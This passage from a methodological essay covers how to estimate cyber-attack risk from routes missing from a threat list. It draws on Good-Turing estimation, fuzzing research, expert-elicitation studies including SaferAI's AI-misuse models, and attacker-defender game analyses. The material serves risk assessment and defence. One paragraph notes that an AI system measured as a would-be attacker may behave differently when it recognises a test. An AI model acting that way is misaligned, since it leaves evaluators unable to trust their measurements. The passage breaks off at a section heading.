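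The larger problem is that an attacker can also make many attempts. If q is at the limit, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is 95%. So 300 clean tests cannot rule out a 95% chance that an attacker will break in within 300 attempts. To bring the upper limit on the attacker's overall chance below 5%, the testers need to make about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker will, all without a success.

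Even that ratio assumes that his attempts resemble theirs. If he is more skilled, or tries a kind of attack they never considered, their clean record is almost no evidence of his chances.

### Routes that appear only once

A clean record is rare in practice, because testers and attackers do keep finding new routes. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to use such discoveries while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Their estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

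(number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations).

If 12 routes appear exactly once in a record of 1,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt uses a new route is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%. An attempt's route is missing from the other 999 attempts only if it appears once in the whole record. So 12 of the 1,000 attempts would each have used a new route if they had come last, and the next attempt should have about the same chance of using one.

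This method avoids the flaw in the "other" category, because a surprise still counts as evidence after analysts have added it to the list. But 1.2% is the chance that a single attempt finds a new route. Until one does, each further attempt has the same chance, so the probability that m attempts all miss is 0.988^m.

| Further attempts | Chance of finding at least one new route |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
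| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 70% |
| 500 | 99.8% |

If the true figure were only 0.6%, 500 attempts would still find a new route 95% of the time. An assessor who enters 0.012 as the leak for a whole year therefore greatly underestimates it if attackers will make hundreds of attempts that year.

Software testers face a similar problem when deciding whether to stop testing. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any exposes an error. *STADS* (2018), by the computer scientist Marcel Böhme, treats fuzzing as a wildlife survey in which each input is a sample and each part of the code it reaches is a species. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next input will reach something new. As long as no error has appeared, this is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one, because an undiscovered error would count as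 something new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to extrapolate the estimate to a given number of further inputs. Assessors of attacks need a similar extrapolation to the number of attempts an attacker can make.

The limit can be very loose. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested it on four programs where they could directly measure the risk of triggering a bug. The average error of the Good-Turing estimate ranged from about 120 to 3,600 times the true risk, partly because one input can reach many pieces of code. In an example they constructed, the hundredth input enters a long unexplored part of a program and raises the number of pieces seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives an impossible probability of 10.21. They propose instead counting the inputs that reach at least one piece seen only once. The example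 has three such inputs, which gives an estimate of 3%. On the four programs, this method reduced the average error to between about 40 and 350 times the true risk.

The correction would help with attack records too, since one intrusion may use several techniques that nobody has seen before. A harder problem is deciding what counts as a separate route. If analysts treat every differently worded phishing email as a new route, nearly all routes appear once and the estimate approaches 100%. If they count all phishing as one route, the estimate from the same record is near zero. How analysts classify attacks depends on their purpose, whereas biologists largely agree on what counts as a species of beetle.

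### When the search learns

Good-Turing also requires each new observation to come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. That holds for a fuzzer that generates inputs at random. Many modern fuzzers instead use greybox fuzzing, which keeps the inputs that reached new code and makes small changes to them, because an input close to a recent discovery is more likely to lead to another.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for random testing substantially understate the risk when the search learns as it runs. They call this effect adaptive bias: the probability of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. An engineer who trusts the estimate may stop testing even though reaching the acceptable level of risk would take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

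Researchers have introduced estimators that allow for adaptive bias, but later tests show how hard the correction is. Lee and Böhme ran greybox fuzzers on eight programs for 24 hours each and compared three estimates with the measured chance of reaching new code. One estimate was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and typically by a factor of about 2,600. The other two, including their own, were typically too high, by factors of about 70 and 33. The errors were this large even though the fuzzers had no opponent, the programs did not change during the search, and the researchers could record every input.

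Attack records have none of these advantages. Defenders close the routes they see, which pushes attackers towards routes that defenders have not seen. Attackers also try to avoid detection, and new methods are more likely than familiar ones to go unnoticed. The record will then contain too few routes seen exactly once, so the estimate will be too low when attackers are most successful at finding new routes.

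### Two teams and their overlap

Assessors can also estimate how many routes remain unseen. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Two independent teams of testers can do the same with attack routes by checking how many of the routes one team found were also found by the other.

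Suppose one team finds 40 routes and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the routes on the first team's list. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 30 routes are half of all the routes there are, so the total is 60:

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

Between them the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different routes, which leaves 10 unseen.

The calculation depends on both teams having a fair chance of finding every route. Suppose there are another 100 routes that neither team has the skill or imagination to find. The teams would still report 40, 30 and 20, and the calculation would still give 10 unseen routes when the true number was 110. Routes that are harder than average for both teams to find also make the estimate too low, but by less. Two teams that search with the same AI model are especially likely to miss the same routes.

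Teams with different specialities produce the opposite error. If one mostly deceives employees and the other mostly attacks software, they will have few routes in common and the estimate will be too high. An overlap of 5 would give an estimate of 240. Assessors could reduce this error by comparing the teams separately on each type of attack, but that would not help with routes that both teams miss.

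A leak term also requires the probability that each unseen route works, not just a count of the routes. If each of the 10 worked with probability 0.02 and an attacker tried them all, the leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With a probability of 0.002 each, it would be about 2%. The teams cannot measure these probabilities for routes they have not found, and the routes they have found may be a poor guide. Once defenders have fixed those 50, the remaining routes are the ones that two capable teams overlooked, and an attacker with different skills may find some of them easy.

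### A hypothesis that makes no predictions

Philosophers of science have a more general reason to doubt that the probability of "everything else" can be estimated from evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, evidence raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers the probability of those that predicted it badly. The catch-all hypothesis is that the truth lies outside the listed hypotheses. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) observe in *New Theory about Old Evidence* that because this hypothesis has no other content, nobody can say how probable it makes any piece of evidence.

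Their example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes a dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive. The chance of this is 0.01⁵ (one in ten billion) for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵ (about 1 in 3,000) for a careless one. If she initially thought the two equally likely, she should now consider a careless kitchen more than three million times as likely as a careful one. But five positives are surprising even for a careless kitchen, and she begins to suspect that something has contaminated her test strips. If so, every test would be positive whatever she ordered.

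Suppose she had given the catch-all a 1% probability before the meal. To revise that figure, she needs x, the probability of five positives if neither of her listed hypotheses is true. The catch-all's probability rises to 98% if x is 1 and falls below 0.01% if x is one in a million. Until she thinks of the contaminated strips, she has no basis for choosing between these values of x.

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists should include a catch-all without giving it a probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn agree and offer two ways to do this. In the "vocal" version, the unknown quantities stay in the equations as symbols. In the "silent" version, every probability is conditional on the truth being on the list. Both versions give the same ratios between listed hypotheses, so the inspector can still say that carelessness is over three million times as likely as care. A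 hypothesis proposed later takes its probability from the catch-all's share, leaving the old ratios unchanged. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that this scheme loses the standard guarantee that a Bayesian who gathers enough evidence will converge on the true hypothesis, and offers a revised scheme that keeps a version of that guarantee.

Ratios may be enough to rank listed routes, but estimating total risk requires the number that Shimony refused to give. A leak term is less demanding than a catch-all hypothesis because it needs a probability for only one outcome, and assessors can always choose that probability. The problem returns when they try to revise it using evidence. SaferAI sets the leak at zero, so its totals are best read as estimates that hold if the list is complete.

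Kaplan and Garrick avoid the problem by assuming that unlisted scenarios occur at a constant rate φ, so the probability of seeing none in a period T is e^(−φT). This assumption is defensible for pumps and pipes, but with attackers the probability also depends on whether they had any reason to look for unlisted routes.

A long period without a successful attack by an unlisted route is weak evidence that such routes are poor if attackers could succeed without searching for one. Suppose an attacker who searches for an unlisted route succeeds 50% of the time if those routes are good and 5% of the time if they are poor, and assessors don't know which is the case. While the listed routes are easy, only 2% of attackers search. The chance that 100 attacks include no success by an unlisted route is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, if the unlisted routes are good, and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%, if they are poor. Seeing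 no such success multiplies the odds that they are poor by only about 2.5. If every attacker had searched, ten unsuccessful attacks would have multiplied those odds by about 600.

### A leak that rises as defences improve

The same reasoning suggests how to repair the leak term. Assessors can split it into two factors, the share of attackers who search for an unlisted route, s, and the probability that a searcher finds one and succeeds, u:

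λ = s × u.

Hardening the listed routes increases s, which raises the leak. In the earlier example, suppose a searcher succeeds half the time and 10% of attackers search before the defenders act. That gives the original leak of 0.05 and a total risk of 0.188. The defenders then harden both listed routes to 0.01. Assuming that searchers also try the listed routes, the new total risk depends on how many attackers search after the hardening.

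| Share who search after hardening | Leak | Total risk | Change from 0.188 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.069 | −63% |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.118 | −37% |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.167 | −11% |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.216 | +15% |

The fixed leak corresponds to the first row. Hardening stops helping when the leak reaches about 0.171, which happens when 34% of attackers search. These figures are risks per attacker, so they leave out the benefit of some attackers giving up altogether. They are also calculated with a constant u, although u could rise if attackers spend more on searching or use better AI.

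Researchers could estimate s from the before-and-after records proposed in the previous section for measuring displacement. About 60 attackers in each period would usually be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 30%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take nearly 700 in each period, and few defenders can follow that many attackers from one method to another. The estimate would be too low if attackers who search successfully are harder to observe than those who fail.

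Assessors could estimate u more practically by running the previous section's fixed-budget search for unlisted routes and recording how often it succeeds. The precision of the estimate depends heavily on the number of trials. If 25 of 50 trials succeed, the 95% interval for u runs from about 36% to 64%. With 30% of attackers searching, the total risk after hardening is then between about 0.13 and 0.21. That range includes the original risk of 0.188, so the assessors could not tell whether the defence had helped. A thousand trials with the same success rate would narrow the range to between 0.16 and 0.18, which is below the original risk.

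A thousand trials with skilled human testers would be very expensive. When the possible attacker is an AI system, assessors can run the same model from the same starting point as often as they can afford, first with the listed routes open and then with them closed, which no one can do with criminals. The first set of runs shows how often the model looks for an unlisted route when it doesn't need one. The second shows how often it looks when it does need one, and how often it succeeds. The results apply only to that model with those tools, and they will mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Assessors would have to repeat the measurements for each new model, since both s and u may change with its capabilities.

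## Asking experts how much the list has missed

When assessors lack the resources to run enough trials to measure the risk from unlisted routes, they can ask experts to judge how much the list has missed, then correct their total risk estimate to match. This completeness adjustment needs few resources, and assessors can use it for attacks that nobody could safely stage as a test. It works only if experts can judge the size of a gap without knowing what is in it, and psychologists have found that people tend to do this badly.

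### Forms of adjustment

Suppose assessors put the yearly chance of a successful attack by listed routes at 0.10, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.20. Experts can express their correction for unlisted routes in four ways.

- A multiplier scales the estimate. Experts who think the list has missed a sixth of the total risk would multiply by 1.2, which gives 0.12.
- An added amount goes on top of the estimate. Adding 0.02 also gives 0.12. This does the same job as a leak term, but for the whole model at once.
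- A wider interval leaves the best guess at 0.10 and extends the range, perhaps up to 0.30.
- A probability of error allows for the whole analysis being flawed. If experts put that probability at 10%, and the risk in that case at 0.30, the result is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30, which is 0.12 again.

Widening the interval is the most modest of these corrections, and there is good evidence that experts' intervals are too narrow. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reviews experiments in which people set bounds that should have had a 98% chance of containing the true value. Between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did.

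These results suggest how much wider the intervals should be. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 98% interval should extend 2.33 standard deviations on each side of the centre. An interval that contains the truth only 80% of the time extends 1.28, so it needs to be about 1.8 times as wide. One that contains the truth half the time needs to be about 3.5 times as wide.

But this corrects only for overconfidence about the listed routes, while missing routes can only make the estimate too low. Widening the interval equally in both directions would leave the best guess unchanged and add some implausibly low values. A reviewer who suspects that routes are missing should raise the upper end, and usually the best guess too.

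### The chance that the analysis is flawed

The fourth form comes from work on catastrophes with very low estimated probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A published estimate gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that is one in a million, that the analysis has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 1% if it is. The total is

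0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the answer.

A 0.1% chance of a flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on a statistical model, that between 1 and 10 papers per 1,000 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws should be higher. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

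To make the probability of a flaw easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. The background theory must be adequate (T), the model built from it must be adequate (M), and the calculations must be correct (C). If calculation errors are independent of the other two,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

With invented values of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.98, the argument has a 78% chance of being sound. A missing attack route belongs under M. "Adequate" here means accurate enough for the purpose, so a list that leaves out only trivial routes still counts as adequate.

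One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but argue that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Their reply is weaker for ordinary cybercrime, where the estimated chance of a successful attack may be 10% or more. A flawed analysis might have overstated the attackers' skill by more than it understated the number of routes. In such cases, assessors need evidence about which kind of error is more likely.

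Another objection is that any argument might be flawed, including one offered to check another, so some doubt always remains. Ord and colleagues answer that the doubt can still shrink. If two independent analyses each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. A second AI risk model reduces the doubt much less if it is built from the same list of scenarios as the first, because both models omit any route missing from the list.

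The formula is harder to apply to attack lists than to physics, because nobody believes that a list of nine cyber scenarios is complete. If A means "the list is complete", P(A) is close to zero and the formula reduces to P(X|not A), the quantity the experts already found hard to estimate. Assessors can avoid this by defining A as, for example, "unlisted routes add less than 0.01 to the risk". Experts then have to estimate how likely that statement is to be true, and how large the risk would be if it is false.

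### The car that fails to start

In an early test of such judgments, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh was for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start, and divided those delays among the branches.

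Other participants saw a pruned tree, with only three of the named branches and "all other problems". They received a warning that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. If they had allowed properly for the missing branches, their figure for "all other problems" would have matched the total for the same causes in the full tree. *Facts vs. Fears* gives the results for college students and for professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

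| Participants and tree | Number of people | Given to "all other problems" | Should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

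Students assigned most of the missing share to the branches still shown. Those who saw the first pruned tree blamed the battery for 43% of the delays, compared with 26% among those who saw the full tree. In a second study, people who saw pruned trees also judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely. So an incomplete diagram can lower people's estimate of the total as well as distort how they divide it.

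Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but their figures show that the mechanics adjusted somewhat more. Students who saw the full tree assigned 39 percentage points to the three branches removed from the first pruned tree. Students who saw the pruned tree moved only 6 of those points to "all other problems", or 16%. The mechanics moved 15.5 points out of 38, or 41%. These are small groups, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject made smaller errors, though they still did not adjust fully.

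Even the mechanics' error would matter in a risk estimate. If unlisted causes make up a share h of the total, assessors should multiply the listed part by 1/(1 − h). The mechanics' estimate of 21.5% gives a multiplier of 1.27, whereas the correct share of 44.1% gives 1.79.

The experiment's "correct" figures come from other people's judgments of the full tree, so it shows that the answers depended on the diagram, but not how often ignition systems really fail. However, the mechanics had an easier task than experts assessing AI risk. They all knew about ignition systems and only had to remember them, whereas an expert asked about unlisted attacks may never have come across the one that matters.

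### Why "other" comes out too small

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the error. The first is availability, which means that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so causes missing from the diagram seem rare. The second is ambiguity, since people may be unsure where a branch ends and count an ignition fault as a battery problem. The third is credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important.

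Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If the problem is availability, experts should write down missing causes before giving a number. If it is ambiguity, assessors should define each listed route more precisely. If it is credibility, assessors should tell experts how the list was compiled and what was dropped from it. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) found that managers made a smaller error when they generated more causes, which supports the first remedy and suggests that availability is at least part of the problem.

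An AI risk panel could apply the remedy with little effort. Each expert could spend an hour working alone to list missing routes before estimating the remainder, so that nobody's suggestions crowd out anyone else's. The assessors would then add the best suggestions to the list. This would probably help most with routes that a panelist already half knows, and least with routes that an attacker can find only by probing the system.

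Listing routes can also make the estimate too high. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable regardless of the evidence, and give the early debate about genetic engineering as an example. An expert who has just spent an hour imagining new attacks may therefore overestimate their probability. Assessors cannot tell whether the exercise has removed one bias or added another without comparing the experts' answers with what happened.

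### What SaferAI asked its experts

The most detailed account of expert judgment in quantitative AI risk modelling comes from SaferAI's cyber project. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on the model of ransomware attacks on small enterprises, one of the project's nine risk models.

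The team used a modified Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them, and then revise them. The model had ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the chance of getting into a network. For each factor, the experts considered five levels of AI capability, each represented by the hardest benchmark task that an AI system could complete. Each expert gave up to 50 estimates per round, each with a range and a written reason. The team skipped factors that were already at least 85% likely to succeed without AI. Between the two rounds, forecasters with strong track records led an online workshop about the disagreements.

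Murray and colleagues chose this procedure partly to reduce overconfidence, and they also gave the experts advice on forecasting and some simple calibration exercises. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wider range, but the experts still differed widely in how closely they followed this pattern. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range, where 1 would be a perfect match, ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts and averaged 0.38. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

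Nine experts could not cover all nine models, so the team also simulated experts by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as each of five imaginary specialists it was given descriptions of. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and in some cases the human panel's estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

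The simulated experts were also less uncertain. Their answers varied less between personas, and their uncertainty did not grow steadily with the AI system's capability. The human experts allowed for increasingly extreme losses as they considered more capable systems, as one would expect for systems that did not yet exist. The SaferAI team suggests that the personas may have been too similar. For the other eight models, the team relied on simulated experts and had one human specialist check their answers for implausible values.

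A panel of this kind may be especially poor at judging what a list has missed. Five personas of one model are likely to overlook the same routes, as are two teams that search with the same AI model, and the personas' agreement would look like evidence that little is missing. An easy test would be to show simulated experts a pruned list of attacks, as Fischhoff and colleagues did with car faults, and check how much they assign to "other".

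The direction of the bias is also uncertain. SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower estimates than humans did, but *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate such panels, mentions an earlier study in which language models rated scenarios higher than people did. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants found recent results with simulated experts promising. They add that checking the estimates against real outcomes is still an unsolved problem, and that groups of human experts disagree enough that even their estimates are an uncertain standard.

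Both panels answered questions about the listed scenarios, and neither had to estimate how much risk lay outside them. The SaferAI report calls entirely new AI-enabled attacks "unknown unknowns" and says that modelling them would need a different approach.

For each level of AI capability, the team could also have asked what share of the harm to small enterprises from this class of attacker would come through sequences of steps that the model did not describe. This would have added only five estimates to the 50. The pruned-tree results suggest that the answers would have been too low, but even low answers would have given readers figures to challenge.

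### Why a multiplier moves the wrong way

Suppose experts recommend a multiplier of 1.2 to account for unlisted routes, and defenders then cut the risk from listed routes from 0.10 to 0.02, as in the earlier example. The amount the multiplier adds falls by 80%, from 0.02 to 0.004, just when attackers have most reason to look for unlisted routes.

What the defenders appear to have achieved depends on the form of adjustment. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which some attackers move to unlisted routes and the risk from those routes rises from 0.02 to 0.05.

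| Adjustment | Total before | Total after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 80% |
| Add 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.040 | 67% |
| 10% chance of a flaw, with a risk of 0.30 if so | 0.12 | 0.048 | 60% |
| Unlisted risk rises to 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.070 | 42% |

With L and U again standing for the listed and unlisted risk, the correct multiplier is

(L + U)/L = 1 + U/L.

The multiplier stays constant only if the defence reduces both risks in the same proportion. If the unlisted risk stays at 0.02, the multiplier should rise from 1.2 to 2, and if the unlisted risk rises to 0.05, the multiplier should be 3.5. A multiplier from before the listed defences existed therefore becomes less useful as those defences improve.

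A fixed multiplier is sometimes reasonable. A factory that trains its maintenance staff better may reduce listed and unlisted faults by about the same percentage. Some security measures work similarly. Reliable backups, for example, limit the damage from ransomware however it gets in. But a filter that blocks one kind of phishing email does not protect against other routes. Assessors who keep using a multiplier should therefore explain why the defence would work equally well against attacks they have not described.

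The added amount and the probability of a flaw work better in this example because their contribution does not shrink when L falls. But like a fixed leak term, neither accounts for attackers switching to unlisted routes, so both overstate the benefit. The defence stops being worthwhile only if the unlisted risk rises above 0.10, five times its original level. A large rise can therefore make an adjustment badly wrong even when the defence is still worthwhile.

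It is better to ask experts to estimate the risk from unlisted routes twice, once under the present defences and once under the proposed ones. They should also estimate how many attackers will give up, how many will keep trying the listed routes, and how many will look for others. Their answers may still be poor, but asking this way avoids assuming that closing one route makes the rest safer.

### Paying a second team to go outside the list

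Experts would be easier to trust if their past estimates had been checked. Weather forecasters get frequent feedback because they find out the next day whether it rained. Experts who estimate how much the list has missed almost never find out how wrong they were. A test that rewards people for finding unlisted routes could provide that feedback.

The test would extend the search described earlier, in which testers with a fixed budget look for routes missing from an existing list. After a first team had written the list, experts would predict how likely a second team is to succeed by a route not on it. The second team would then see the list and be paid only for successes by unlisted routes. Independent judges would check each success on a safe copy of the system and use rules fixed in advance to decide whether the route was new. Without such rules, the second team would have an incentive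 to present a small variation on a listed attack as new, and the first team to claim that its vague entries covered everything.

Repeating this on many systems would show how far to correct the experts' estimates. Suppose the experts give the second team a 20% chance of success on each of 40 systems, and it succeeds on 24 (60%). The experts' odds were 1 to 4, while the observed odds were 3 to 2, six times as high. If the same experts gave a 5% chance for a new system, multiplying the odds by six would raise the probability to about 24%.

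Forty systems would still leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for the second team's success rate runs from about 45% to 75%, so the corrected figure for the new system could be from about 15% to 39%. The correction would also apply only to similar systems, and to attackers with about the same skill and resources as the second team.

Showing the second team the list saves it from wasting effort on routes that earn nothing, and puts it in the position of an attacker who can see where the defences are. But the pruned-tree experiments suggest that a list also holds people's attention on what it contains. Assessors could test for this by withholding the list from half of the teams and still counting only their successes outside it. If those teams found more new routes than the others, the list would be narrowing the search.

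The size of the reward also affects how long the second team searches. In the earlier search model, an attacker who pays $1,000 to examine each route stops at a success rate of 96% when the prize is $1 million, but at 55% when it is $10,000. A small reward may therefore produce a reassuring result because the team had little reason to continue. Assessors who cannot offer a reward that matches the value of the real target should at least report how long the team searched and why it stopped.

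Bug bounties and red-team competitions already contain part of this test. A bounty programme that pays only for the first report of each flaw encourages people to look where others have not. To test whether a list is complete, the organisers would also need to seal a list of expected routes beforehand, collect experts' predictions, and sort the successful attacks into listed and unlisted. They could publish the number in each group and how it compared with the predictions without revealing how any attack worked.

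Repeating the test after defenders have hardened the listed routes would show whether experts allow for displacement. The second team would need to be free to use any route and be paid for any success, because a team paid only for unlisted routes would search for them whether or not the listed ones were open. If the experts predicted that successes by unlisted routes would fall along with the rest, but those successes rose instead, the experts would have been applying a multiplier in their heads without being asked to.

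## Modelling the attacker's choice as a game

Analysts can use an attacker-defender model to try to calculate how many attackers will switch routes, which is the hardest step, instead of leaving it to experts' intuition. The analyst lists the attacker's options and aims, works out which option best serves those aims against each defence, and chooses a defence with that response in mind. Many of these models come from research on terrorism, where analysts disagreed in the years after 2001 about whether experts can usefully assign a probability to an attack.

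### The bioterrorism dispute

A 2004 presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security to regularly assess the threat from biological weapons. For its first assessment, in 2006, the department used event trees, a method from nuclear engineering. Experts supplied a probability for every branch, including those that represented a terrorist group's decisions.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, convened a committee in August 2006 to review the work. In the committee's 2008 report, the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* criticizes the assessment for treating terrorists' decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how much damage each choice would do. The committee thought the resulting rankings of pathogens were probably skewed by an amount nobody could assess,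 and it advised the department not to base decisions on them until it had fixed the problems. It wanted models in which terrorists observe the defences and choose whatever best serves their aims, so that the analysis would produce attack probabilities rather than take them as inputs.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of expert probabilities. They start from a formula that is common in homeland security:

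Risk = P(attack) × P(success | attack) × consequences.

They concede that the first factor is the hardest to estimate, but point out that intelligence agencies make such judgments anyway, in words that readers misunderstand. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, while the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the other authors what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against.

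To deal with adaptation, they propose assessing probabilities under the present defences and reassessing them whenever the defences change. They argue that all probabilities depend on what the assessor knows, so there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and natural hazards in this respect. They also doubt that terrorists notice every new defence, since it is nearly impossible to tell whether an adversary knows about a measure and has changed his plans because of it. They would therefore show decision makers both the original and the revised risk.

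The Yugoslavia story is a good argument for using numbers instead of words, but those numbers could equally come from a model of the attacker's choice. Reassessment is also sound advice, but someone still has to predict how attackers will respond. Ezell and colleagues leave that prediction mainly to intelligence analysts, whereas the committee wanted to derive it from the attacker's aims.

### Rankings that attackers can read

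Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that conditioning on knowledge is different when the attacker may know, or care about, what the assessor concluded. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has read the ranking avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard, so he chooses the middle one. Whatever order the experts choose, he will not carry out the attacks they ranked most likely.

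An attacker who doubts his own judgment might instead pick the attack that the defender's experts rate most likely to succeed. The ranking then proves correct only because the attacker follows it, and Brown and Cox remark that a random number generator would have been just as accurate. The same ranking can therefore be perfectly right or badly wrong depending on how the attacker chooses, which the formula for risk leaves out.

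Secrecy would prevent both problems, but it would not make records of past attacks safe to use. Brown and Cox invent a record of two types of attack, and suppose that the attackers know, but the defender doesn't, that elite teams carried out some of the attacks.

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
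| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each kind of attacker succeeds about twice as often with type B as with type A. But the defender sees only the bottom row and concludes that type A is about four times as dangerous. Type A looks worse only because the elite teams mostly used it. If better defences against type A pushed every attacker to type B, and each kind kept its success rate with type B, the overall share of successful attacks would rise from 29% to 49%.

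The figure for elite type B attacks rests on 11 cases, so a real analyst would treat it with caution. Still, the table shows why it can be a mistake to leave a route off a list because attacks of that kind have usually failed. Those attacks may have failed more because of who attempted them than because the route is ineffective.

### An attacker who does research first

In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance, but not both. Both sides know these figures, and the attacker cares only about success. If the defender has done nothing, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one of the plans, or spread the same budget over both and cut it to 200,000 for each. The example doesn't depend on a leaked ranking or a misleading record.

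Plan B looks like the obvious one to defend against, since the attacker will prefer it. But suppose he can first find out whether plan B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he falls back on plan A, which still works 30% of the time. Defending only against plan B saves

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives

on average. Splitting the defence saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives.

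The table gives the expected deaths under the same assumptions. In the last column, the attacker can research both plans and uses plan A whenever both would work.

| Defence | No research | Research on B | Research on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| B only | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Both, lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who protects only against B and ignores the attacker's research expects 60,000 deaths. The true figure is three times as high if the attacker can research B, and nearly six times as high if he can research both. The light defence performs almost equally well in every column. If the defender knows that the attacker can research either B or nothing, splitting is better when the chance that he can research B exceeds 62.5%.

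Research matters only if it can change which plan the attacker chooses. In another version of the example, it puts plan B's chance of success at either 80% or 40%, and plan A's at either 35% or 25%. Plan B is the better choice whatever he learns, so here the defender is right to defend only against B.

Brown and Cox draw one conclusion that their numbers do not support. They say that the risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because that is the only case in which he might find that neither works and decide not to attack. The probability of an attack does fall, from 100% to 72%. But every attack he launches then succeeds, so without a defence the expected death toll is 720,000, which is higher than the 600,000 expected if he can do no research.

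The chance that the attacker uses plan A is 0, 30% or 40%, depending on what he can find out. The defender can't tell which without knowing the attacker's research opportunities, so Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which prepares for the worst case within such a range. They also mention attackers who discover attractive options that the defender has overlooked, but both plans in their example are already on the defender's list.

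### Defender, attacker, defender

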